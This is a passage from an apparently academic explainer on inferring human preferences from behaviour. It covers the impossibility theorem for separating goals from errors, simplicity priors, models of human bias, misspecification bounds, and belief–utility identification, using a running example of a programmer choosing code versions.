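Any pair also has a reversed counterpart. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) is compatible with π whenever (p, R) is, because the two sign changes cancel:

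−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

For Ana, this gives five explanations, counting the sensible one.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Clear every day | Takes the best version on calm days and the first on the list under a deadline | Clear every day |
| Sensible, reversed | To avoid Clear every day | Takes the worst version on calm days and the first on the list under a deadline | Fast every day |
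| Indifferent | Nothing | Takes Clear on calm days and Fast under a deadline, whatever she wants | Anything |
| Greedy | Clear on calm days, Fast under a deadline | Takes the best version | What she takes already |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly what she takes | Takes the worst version | Fast on calm days, Clear under a deadline |

The five explanations predict the same log entries, but a solver that tried to serve Ana would act differently under each of them.

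The greedy explanation is plausible in this small example, since it describes someone who wants speed when time is short. But it becomes absurd when we apply it to her whole life, because it turns every mistake into a goal. If she once adopts a routine that deletes customer orders, the greedy explanation implies that she wanted to delete them.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

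Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This preference, known as Occam's razor, appears to rule out the anti-greedy explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better than list them.

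Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). If we apply its planner to its reward function, we get Ana's policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into a degenerate pair:

1. For the indifferent pair, add an instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward, and set every reward to 0.
2. For the greedy pair, give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, and add an instruction to take the highest reward.
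3. For the anti-greedy pair, do the same and then reverse both parts.

The extra code is the same whether the person is simple or complicated, but its length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if these three conversions, and the reversal of an arbitrary pair, each add at most c bits to the shortest program. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. If that simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits.

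The reversed pair is also close in length to the sensible explanation. Reversing either one gives the other and adds at most c bits, so their lengths differ by at most c bits.

How much this weakens Occam's razor depends on c. A standard way to turn complexity into probability is to halve an explanation's weight for every extra bit. If c is 10, the reversed explanation has at least 1/1,024 of the weight of the sensible one. A solver that averaged these two explanations would still serve Ana well, because the weight on −R would cancel only a small part of the weight on R. If c is 100, the guaranteed weight is negligible. The NIPS reviewer made a related criticism of an earlier draft, whose results weakened as a similar constant grew, and asked for an upper bound on that constant.

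But more data can't increase the difference beyond c bits, because Ana's reversed explanation agrees with the original on every choice she could make. By contrast, when two scientific theories make different predictions, enough evidence can make one overwhelmingly more probable, however simple the other is.

These results also depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the sensible explanation is a single 0 and all others are extremely long, but only by already knowing which explanation is sensible. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann's condition is fairly mild, since ordinary languages can flip a sign or search for the highest score in a few lines.

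### Is the sensible explanation among the simplest?

The proofs do not rule out that the sensible explanation is itself the simplest, with the degenerate ones slightly longer. In that case, always picking the shortest program would give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is not the simplest, but they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. They note that a formal definition of "sensible" would itself probably solve the problem.

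One argument is that human error is very complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A complete explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging whether someone is being irrational may feel easy and still be very hard to program, as social skills are.

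They also argue that sensible explanations depend on who gives them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of Ana's behaviour would therefore contain information about the person who judged her as well as about her policy. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that separates goals from errors.

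The first argument doesn't establish the conjecture by itself, because it shows only that the sensible explanation is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest program for Ana's policy. Ana's choices come from a process in her brain, and the shortest program that imitates that process might represent what she wants and how she errs. The indifferent explanation would then contain the sensible one, because it would consist of a program that calculates what a person who wanted readable code and panicked under pressure would do, plus the claim that Ana wants nothing.

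The same point applies to physics. We could explain all events by laws acting on initial conditions, or by empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. The second explanation is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the events, because it can include that program. Its existence doesn't show that physicists who look for simple theories will end up with it.

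The paper's best reply is that the sensible explanation contains extra information. From it, one can calculate how far each of Ana's choices falls short of the best one for her. That shortfall is 1 on deadline days and 0 on calm days, and for a real person it would vary in complicated ways across situations. In the degenerate explanations it is constant, and in the indifferent and greedy ones it is always zero. A program for the sensible explanation therefore has to generate both her policy and a complicated pattern of errors. It has to be longer than a program for a degenerate explanation, unless there is a simple way to calculate the errors from the policy.

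This reply is convincing if the shortest program for Ana's policy has no parts that correspond to wants and errors. If it does have such parts, identifying them takes very little extra code. The conjecture therefore depends partly on how compactly one can describe human behaviour without mentioning goals, which nobody knows. One NIPS reviewer called a version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the response to the reviews. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments involving humans.

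Later work often cites the paper for its better-supported conclusion. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer the preferences of irrational agents. The first theorem supports that claim if "alone" means without any assumption about the planner. The stronger claim, that a preference for simplicity would select a wrong explanation, depends on the conjecture.

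### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count how long a program takes to run, which seems to favour the greedy explanation unfairly. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to check every action, and each check runs Ana's policy again. With a hundred versions to choose from, this would take about a hundred times as long as running the policy once.

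Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that also count running time. One adds the running time to the program's length, and the other adds its logarithm. Neither excludes the indifferent explanation, because its planner ignores the rewards and only has to run the policy once. Nor do they exclude the greedy explanation if the planner can read the reward function's code, because it can then detect that the code is just a wrapper around the policy and run the policy directly. Their sketched proof shows that the degenerate explanations remain close to the simplest one. It doesn't show that the sensible explanation is far from the simplest, so a measure that counts time could still favour the right answer.

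Penalising only complicated rewards doesn't help, because the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward function. Penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but still allows combinations of them, such as describing Ana as greedy on calm days and indifferent on deadline days. One can distribute the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion by choosing how to divide up the situations. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most such proposals they have heard were attempts to avoid the theorem, without a principled account of planners and rewards.

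### If people can do it

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Ana's colleagues would probably all reject the idea that she hates Clear and chooses it by mistake. This agreement seems to count against the theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too. Behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's goals, so if people reach similar conclusions about them, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

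Inferring from people's agreement that they make assumptions beyond simplicity again relies on the conjecture. If the sensible explanation were also the simplest, people could agree because they all prefer simple explanations. Agreement also doesn't show that people are right. Ana's colleagues may all interpret her by imagining what they would want in her place, and if she differed from them, they would all misjudge her in the same way.

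The paper uses disagreement between people as evidence that sensible explanations are complex, and agreement as evidence that people share assumptions. The two claims are compatible if people agree about ordinary cases and disagree about harder ones. For example, nearly everyone would say that someone who reaches for an umbrella wants to stay dry, but far fewer would agree on whether Ana's choice of Fast under a deadline is a mistake.

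### Why a perfect model of behaviour isn't enough

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without complexity theory in the essay *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then trying to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every difficulty of collecting and processing data, but he considers it far from solved.

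Christiano's argument starts from what the inferred goals are for. If a solver only has to match human experts, it can imitate them, and a more accurate model of their behaviour is a better one. If it has to outperform them, imitation isn't enough. The solver then needs a model of their errors to tell which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes.

The usual methods of machine learning can't identify the right error model, because they reward accurate prediction. If one error model treats Ana's deadline choices as panic and another treats them as good sense, both predict the same choices, so comparing their accuracy can't show which is right. Researchers have mostly used very simple error models, such as noisy rationality. Christiano doubts that a realistic one would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

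He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people can behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. This makes it feasible to learn how someone wants to drive from one place to another, but he thinks the approach probably can't work for designing a city or running a company.

Even a complete understanding of the brain might not reveal a person's goals. Evolution shaped human decisions, so the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we wanted to know. Christiano thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. In that case, there might be no fact about whether Ana's haste on deadline days is part of what she wants or a mistake.

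## Where the missing assumptions about human error can come from

Ana adopts Clear on calm days and Fast under a deadline. To decide whether Fast is a mistake, an analyst needs an assumption about how she errs, and her behaviour alone can't supply it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, give a simple way to compare such assumptions. Let D be the decision a person makes, and D\* the decision she would make if she had thought carefully about all the information available at the time. Her error is

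ε = D − D\*.

An economist who takes choices at face value assumes that ε is zero. Whoever enrolls employees in a pension plan by default assumes that they all err in the same direction, by saving too little. Designers of recommender systems, which suggest what similar people chose, assume that errors average out. If Ana errs only under pressure, an analyst needs a more detailed account of ε.

### Writing known biases into the model

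One approach is to build biases that psychologists have documented into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its model of a person includes how much she likes each place to eat, which places she thinks are open, how steeply she discounts, and how noisy her choices are. The algorithm tries many combinations of these values and calculates how probable her observed walk through a small town would be under each.

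In one example, a person walks to a donut shop twice. On a third walk, she goes to a vegetarian cafe, taking a detour that avoids passing the donuts. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that she prefers donuts and treats the third walk as noise. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because the detour suggests that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also concluded that she prefers the cafe.

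Both figures are close to even, and agreement with human judges shows only that the algorithm's interpretations of behaviour roughly match people's. The conclusion also depends on the normative assumption that the undiscounted utilities are what she wants and the pull of nearby donuts is a bias. One could also say that she really wants donuts whenever they are near.

A model that leaves out a bias can misjudge what a person wants. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational person in her position would do it on the first day or never. So after she has waited six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort of doing it. When she does the task, the estimate returns to roughly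 where it started, because the model can only explain the whole sequence as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

A known bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, because experimenters can't look up a real person's true rewards to check an inference. In one simulation, a driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she drove in much the same way under all four, and an observer gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about which one she had. When she planned only three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the observer gained 0.70 units.

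This works only if the observer knows about the bias. Observers who wrongly assumed noisy rationality sometimes reached worse conclusions than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. In many cases, though, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

Ludwig and colleagues point out that most findings in behavioural economics give the direction of a bias but not its strength. Under the gambler's fallacy, for example, a doctor who has just seen several positive cases becomes more likely to call the next one negative. To correct for this, an algorithm would need an estimate of how much that probability changes with each additional positive case.

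### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner. They simulated people moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a set of rewards into a policy. They could then search for the rewards that made the network reproduce a simulated person's behaviour.

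They knew this can't work if the planner could be anything, so they tried two extra assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 tasks so it could learn how the person planned, then inferred the rewards for 1,000 others. In the other, they provided no rewards but started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. Both versions assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all types of people.

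| Assumption about the person | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-rational start | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without either | 2.6% |

The version with neither assumption predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. When the person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72.4% of her moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version with a near-rational start. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

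Steinhardt and Evans explain how this can happen with real people. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her actions. A model with the right goal could do worse if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues it. The details of her work might reveal its purpose, which would favour the second model. But Steinhardt and Evans note that models built on an underlying mechanism have predicted less accurately than simpler ones in the past. For example, language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models based on grammatical structure.

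For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planner, a network trained on known rewards, recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks would reduce it.

The solver's operator could create tasks with known rewards by paying Ana a large bonus for adopting the fastest version. Her wrong choices would then show how she errs, including under a deadline. But the operator would have to assume that the bonus outweighs everything else she cares about and that she makes the same errors when there is no bonus.

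### When the error model is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much small mistakes in the model can distort the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in a reward function on a scale from 0, when it ranks all policies correctly, to 1, when it is the exact opposite of the true one. For noisily rational people, a wrong value for the precision does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. But if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a level they consider very large. The same is true if the analyst is slightly wrong about where each action leads.

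In Ana's project, a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that a tidy day is worth 200 to her, that adopting Clear is 99 worse for her at first than adopting Fast, and that her discount factor is 0.5. The tidy day comes a day later, so it counts for 100. Clear is therefore better for her by 100 − 99 = 1, and she chooses it 73% of the time. An analyst who knows the value of a tidy day but assumes a discount factor of 0.51 will count the benefit as 102. To explain the same choices, the analyst must conclude that Clear is 101 worse at first. If a solver later plans for her with this figure and the correct discount factor, it will calculate 100 − 101 = −1 and pick Fast.

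The example needs large rewards and penalties that almost cancel out. Worst-case results include such cases, however rare. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't among them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for a wide range of models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed choice rates remove any useful guarantee. A single pair of versions shows why. If Ana takes Clear 50.1% of the time, she slightly prefers it, and if she takes it 49.9% of the time, she slightly prefers Fast. An analyst could easily confuse these rates, and the two preferences are opposites on Skalse and Abate's scale. But the scale doesn't measure the size of a preference, and confusing these two would leave Ana almost no worse off.

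Skalse and Abate have a more favourable result in their longer paper. If a person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and takes every other action at least sometimes, an analyst who assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best policies correctly, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow. The result does not apply if a bias makes a worse action more common than the best one, as happens with Ana on deadline days if choosing Fast really is a mistake.

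Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct people who differ only slightly from the assumed model and whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. But the construction changes a person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

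E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)].

Here θ\* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ is the inferred ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's choice probabilities π̃ differ from the person's actual probabilities π\*, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when the data distinguish more sharply between reward parameters. A better error model therefore gives a smaller bound on the reward error. Suppose Ana's preference for Clear should lead her to choose it 75% of the time, but a slight bias raises the rate to 80%. The analyst then infers a utility difference of 1.39 instead of 1.10, and a smaller bias would produce a smaller error.

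Roughly, the condition requires that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, raising that reward further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. But in their experiments with grids and a moon-landing game, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

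The two groups disagree partly because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate's worst cases rely on different reward functions that fit equally well. Hong and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for a choice between two versions with no later consequences, but much less reasonable for the goals behind a long sequence of choices, where potential shaping leaves many candidate reward functions.

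### What people say about their choices

Another way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to ask the person who made it. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier. Such regret is evidence that people erred by their own standards, but it doesn't show what they should have given up to save more. When employees at one company discussed their savings with an adviser, 28% increased them immediately, 56% chose to do so at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. A model in which everyone saves too little would have been wrong about the last group.

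The solver's operator could ask Ana a week later whether she regrets adopting Fast. If she regrets it after deadlines and never regrets adopting Clear, this supports the idea that she panics. But regret can also come from later information, and D\* depends only on what she could have known when she chose. If the deadline moved after she adopted Fast, she may wish she had taken Clear even though Fast was sensible at the time.

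Ana's answers are also behaviour, so the impossibility theorem applies to them too. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) notes that we can always interpret a person as perfectly rational and treat everything she says as an attempt to achieve some effect, as with a dishonest politician's speech. To use Ana's regret as evidence, we have to assume that she usually means what she says and that her later judgement is closer to what she wants.

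In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the two have the same preferences behind them but different biases, the differences between them must come from bias. Suppose that Ana takes Clear over Fast 80% of the time, but approves of Clear over Fast only 60% of the time when she reviews the same pairs later. If u is her true utility difference, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases in her actions and her approval, then

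u + b₁ = 1.39 and u + b₂ = 0.41.

Subtracting gives b₁ − b₂ = 0.98, so her actions, her approval, or both are biased. But two equations are not enough to determine three unknowns. Her actions may overstate her preference for Clear, or her approval may understate it, and a bias that affects both equally cancels out in the subtraction. Martin expects that some explicit labelling of biases would still be necessary, though perhaps much less of it.

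Changing how a choice is presented can also reveal errors. In New York City, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. When Fishbane and colleagues redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. Some people had evidently missed court because they were confused, not because they preferred not to go. Ludwig and colleagues propose a general test, in which a choice counts as well considered if it doesn't change when the person sees new framings and suggestions. They call the test imperfect. A person could pass it out of stubbornness, or because they have a false belief that none of the new framings corrects.

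### Assumptions absorbed from human text

People rarely need such tests to understand one another. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned the practical importance of the impossibility theorem by pointing to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to think that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Yet a father playing chess with his young daughter may well try to lose and fail, because she doesn't see the chance he has left her. We tell the two cases apart by what we know about world champions, prize money and parents, very little of which is visible in the moves.

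Much of this knowledge is in written text, and language models learn it from there. GPT-3, an early language model, gave sensible answers to two questions in which Kasparov makes the same inferior queen move. When his opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, it answered that he definitely wanted to win. When his opponent was his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. These are easy cases, yet an earlier version that wasn't trained on human feedback gave various unhelpful answers to the same questions. The text may contain the right assumptions, but the model seems to have needed human feedback to apply them reliably.

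Language models also learn views about what counts as an error. In a classic study, 85% of students said they would spend the last tenth of a $10 million research budget on a plane after learning that a competitor had built a better and cheaper one. Most students who weren't told about the earlier spending said they would not invest. When Ludwig and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-4o, its answer was to ignore the money already spent. It therefore treated the students' reluctance to waste their earlier investment as a mistake rather than something they wanted for its own sake.

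Before such models were widely available, Armstrong described two ways this could turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases let an algorithm start to make sense of psychology papers and fiction, from which it learns the rest. In the pessimistic one, it can't interpret this material as people do unless it already understands minds as they do. Some biases may also be too similar to preferences for an algorithm to tell them apart from a few examples. Armstrong considers anchoring, the bias in the experiment with social security numbers, formally very close to a matter of taste. In that case, the algorithm would sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors elsewhere, and greater intelligence wouldn't help.

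The success of language models with ordinary cases is evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic scenario, but it is weaker evidence about unusual cases, which few people have written about. Ludwig and colleagues also cite Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) as showing that language models can seem to understand psychology and behavioural economics without really doing so. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may do better than these findings suggest.

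Whether the borrowed assumptions are good enough depends on their use. A model that has learned from human writing will probably identify an obvious mistake, such as adopting a routine that deletes customer orders. It can at best reproduce the range of people's opinions where they disagree, as they do about Fast under a deadline, and it may also reproduce errors that most writers share. Relying on the model's classifications is also risky, because a solver that searches for outputs the model will classify as what Ana wants may find some that it classifies wrongly.

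### Solvers with and without human text

A solver trained on large amounts of human text has these assumptions before it receives any records of adoptions. If Ana takes Fast only on deadline days, the solver can use the many descriptions in that text of people who rushed their work and regretted it to interpret her choices. Developers who don't want such a solver to learn what she wants can therefore take little reassurance from the impossibility theorem.

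A solver trained only on sorting routines and their running times has no information about deadlines or regret. If its developers add the adoption log, it can learn to predict that Ana will take Fast on certain days, but it has no basis for deciding whether that is a mistake. The developers may unintentionally supply one by fitting a reward model to the log with the logit rule. This assumes that whatever people choose more often is better for them, so the solver will count any choice made in panic as a preference.

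Developers may also find it hard to keep human text out of the training data. Programmers often leave comments in their code explaining what they were trying to do and what they would have done with more time. If Ana's file contains the comment "quick fix for the release, clean up later", a solver that can read it has good reason to think Fast was a compromise.

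## Telling what people want from what they believe

Even when a person reasons well and acts on her own judgement, her choices may not show what she wants, because they also depend on what she believes. Suppose the solver offers Ana a patch, a small repair to her program. The patch is worth 10 to her if it works and nothing if it fails, and she thinks it has a 90% chance of working, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. Another patch would be worth 18 if it worked, but she gives it only a 50% chance, so it is also worth 9. She would adopt either patch over any alternative worth less than 9, and under noisy rationality she would adopt them at the same rate. At best, an analyst with unlimited data on her adoptions can recover the 9, but not the value and probability that produced it.

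The difference matters as soon as Ana's beliefs change. If the solver proves that the patch works and she trusts the proof, adopting the patch is worth 10 to her in one case and 18 in the other. Suppose another repair is certain to be worth 12 to her. Before the proof, she would choose that repair in both cases. After the proof, she would switch to the patch only in the case where it is worth 18.

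### Why bets don't reveal beliefs

An old idea in decision theory is that we can learn a person's beliefs from the bets she accepts. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if her choices between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms, they fit expected utility with exactly one probability for each event. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens, and Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that choices can't confirm this assumption.

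Suppose one version of Ana's routine saves a second per order only on busy days, another saves a second per order only on quiet days, and she is indifferent between them. She may consider busy and quiet days equally likely and value a saved second the same on both. Or she may think that only a third of days will be busy, but value a saved second twice as much on those days because customers are waiting. She would then also be indifferent, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

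This works for any set of choices that fits expected utility. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, such as a busy day, and u(x) the utility of outcome x. For any other probabilities q that give every state some chance,

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s) · u(x)].

If we replace a person's probabilities p with different probabilities q and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), every option keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that nobody can test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are the person's actual beliefs.

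Other kinds of data can help. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of choices, between lotteries that specify the chance of each combination of state and prize. An analyst might ask Ana which version she would take if she knew that half of all days were busy. Her answer would depend only on how much a saved second matters to her on each kind of day, so comparing it with her ordinary choices would give information about her beliefs. The analyst could also ask her how likely she thinks a busy day is, but would have to assume that her answer is sincere and that she acts on it.

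Choices alone can be enough if Ana can influence which state occurs, an idea that goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961. Suppose her choices fit a model in which she times each release to suit the version she adopted, so that the chance of a busy day is 50% with one version and 80% with the other. A rival explanation would multiply the probability of busy days by some number a and that of quiet days by some number b. The new probabilities must still add up to 1 for both versions:

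0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no rival explanation of this form exists. With the first equation alone, a = 2/3 and b = 4/3 would also work. These values describe the case where a third of days are busy.

Baccelli shows that the same argument can identify the beliefs of some people who don't maximise expected utility. For example, a very cautious person might judge each option by the least favourable of several probabilities she considers possible, so the probability she uses varies between options even if she can't influence anything. Both results assume that the extra value of a saved second on busy days doesn't depend on which version she adopts. They also don't help identify the beliefs of a person who maximises expected utility and can't influence events, which is how most models of choice describe people.

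### When the analyst knows the odds

If we know what Ana believes, her uncertainty becomes useful. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study yes-or-no decisions in which a person can make two kinds of mistake. In Ana's case, she can adopt a patch that fails, at a cost of c, or decline one that would have worked, at a cost of 1 − c. If a patch works with probability q, the expected cost of adopting it is (1 − q)c, and the expected cost of declining it is q(1 − c). Adopting is at least as good when

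(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c.

An analyst can therefore find c by looking for the probability of success at which Ana starts to adopt patches. If she takes every patch with at least a 70% chance of working and no others, c is 0.7, and a failed patch is about 2.3 times as bad for her as a missed one.

Decisions without uncertainty don't reveal c. If Ana knows which patches work, she adopts those and declines the rest, however much she hates either mistake. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then reliably estimate c. In their example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but decisions about a traveller with symptoms and no test show how people weigh freedom of movement against public health.

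With uncertainty, the required number of decisions is modest. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how often the probability of success falls close to c. If Ana's patches are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so that p_c is 1, then 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patches near her threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

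The method also tolerates some errors of judgement. An emergency doctor might decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack using blood pressure and heart rate, and ignore the other test results. If she makes the best use of the information she does consider, the analyst can still recover how she weighs the two mistakes. This is possible even if the analyst doesn't know what she ignores, but it takes more decisions and a further technical condition. Such results avoid the impossibility theorem about unknown planners because they allow only this kind of error.

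They also assume that the analyst knows the odds and that the person uses them correctly. Suppose Ana considers both mistakes equally bad, so c is 0.5, but believes that every patch is 20 percentage points less likely to work than it really is. She will then adopt a patch only if its true probability of working is at least 70%. The analyst will infer that c is 0.7 and mistake her pessimism for a strong dislike of failed patches.

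### Learning from misperceived results

People usually learn the odds from experience, and they may misjudge that experience too. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect such misjudgments from a person's actions. They use a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error. On each round, a person picks one of several options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. She updates her beliefs after seeing the result and picks again.

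Their simulated users choose by *Thompson sampling*. Each user has a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest value. She therefore tries uncertain options now and then, but increasingly settles on the one that seems best. The observer sees which options she picks, but not whether they succeed or whether she thinks they did.

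A user with a *fixed perceptual bias* recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose Ana's Clear versions work 80% of the time and her Fast versions 40%. She recognises 90% of successes, but mistakes 30% of failures for successes because she tests the code too briefly.

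| Version | True success rate | Rate that Ana perceives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 |
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

Biechy and colleagues prove that her actions are statistically identical to those of an unbiased person whose versions really do work 78% and 54% of the time. The proof compares the two people round by round:

1. Both start with the same beliefs and the same way of choosing, so their first choices have the same probabilities.
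2. Whichever version they pick, both see a success with the same probability, 0.78 for Clear and 0.54 for Fast.
3. Their histories of choices and perceived results are therefore equally likely to take any given form, and people with the same history have the same beliefs.
4. Their next choices then have the same probabilities too, and the argument repeats for every later round.

The observer sees only the choices from these histories, so no sequence of choices is evidence for either explanation. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Ana is biased will still think so after a million choices. In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, several statistical classifiers correctly guessed whether a user was biased 50% of the time, the same as chance.

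A severe bias can reverse what someone appears to want. If u were 0.3 and v were 0.8, Ana would think Clear worked 40% of the time and Fast 60%. She would come to favour Fast, just as an unbiased person would if Fast really were better.

Biechy and colleagues assume that both people want the code to work, so their theorem is about beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies to wants. Suppose Ana sees every result correctly but is satisfied with 90% of the routines that work and 30% of those that fail, perhaps because she sometimes only needs something to show at a meeting. If she learns in the same way which versions satisfy her, her choices will again be the same.

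The theorem depends on the observer not knowing how often the versions work. If the solver's operator had tested them, it could compare Ana's behaviour with what an unbiased person would do at success rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The comparison could show that something about her is unusual, but not whether she misjudges failures or doesn't mind some of them.

### Testing for bias with deliberate failures

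Biechy and colleagues also study *confirmation bias*, in which a person discounts evidence against what she already believes. In their model, she always recognises a success, but the more she trusts an option, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. She can therefore get stuck with a poor option forever. In one simulation with four options, users began with a favourable view of an option that worked half the time, while another worked 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, they got stuck on the option they had first favoured and became ever more certain that it worked. After 1,000 rounds, the shortfall from always choosing the best option was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones.

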